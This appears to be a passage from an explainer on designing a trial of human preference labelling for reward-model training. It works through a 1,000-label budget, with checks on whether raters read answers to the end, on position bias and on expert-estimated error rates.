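Most datasets will contain several of these problems at once, so a developer with a limited budget has to combine protocols. Suppose the budget is 1,000 labels, as a trial before a much larger collection. Twenty raters give 45 labels each and experts give the other 100:

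| Use | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, one label each | 600 | Training data |
| Edited pairs with an early error | 100 | Do raters read the openings? |
| Edited pairs with a late error | 100 | Do they read to the end? |
| Repeats by the same rater, in reverse order | 100 | Does position matter? |
| Expert labels on a random sample of the new pairs | 100 | How many ordinary labels are wrong? |

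In each task, raters see the answers one at a time in random order and accept or reject each. They then see both together and choose one, or answer "tie", "neither" or "cannot tell". The experts also get quotations from reliable sources for both answers. If an ordinary task takes four minutes and an expert task takes 15, the trial needs 60 hours of raters' time and 25 hours of experts' time.

Suppose 88 of the 100 labels on early errors favour the correct version, 4 favour the altered one, and the rest are ties or other responses. About 84% of raters then noticed the error. For late errors, the figures are 58 and 14, so about 44% noticed, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, or somewhat more because each rater contributes several labels. Raters are clearly missing many of the late errors, so the developer should shorten the answers or try a claim-by-claim view before collecting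 more labels.

In the repeated tasks, a rater who switches answers has picked the same position twice. If 22 raters switch and 17 of them pick the first position both times, position probably affects their choices. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The random order already limits this bias, so the developer only needs to keep it.

Suppose the experts disagree with the ordinary label on 18 of their 100 pairs. If the experts are right, between 11% and 27% of the ordinary labels are wrong, or about 66 to 162 of the 600. This gives the developer an estimate of the error rate for pairs of this kind. If most of the 18 concern medicine, sending medical prompts to experts would probably help more than slowing down every rater.

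The trial can't establish the right gaps, because one label per pair gives no choice shares. To measure choice shares, the developer could have all 20 raters judge the same 30 new pairs. That would also take 600 labels, but the reward model would have 30 pairs to learn from instead of 600.
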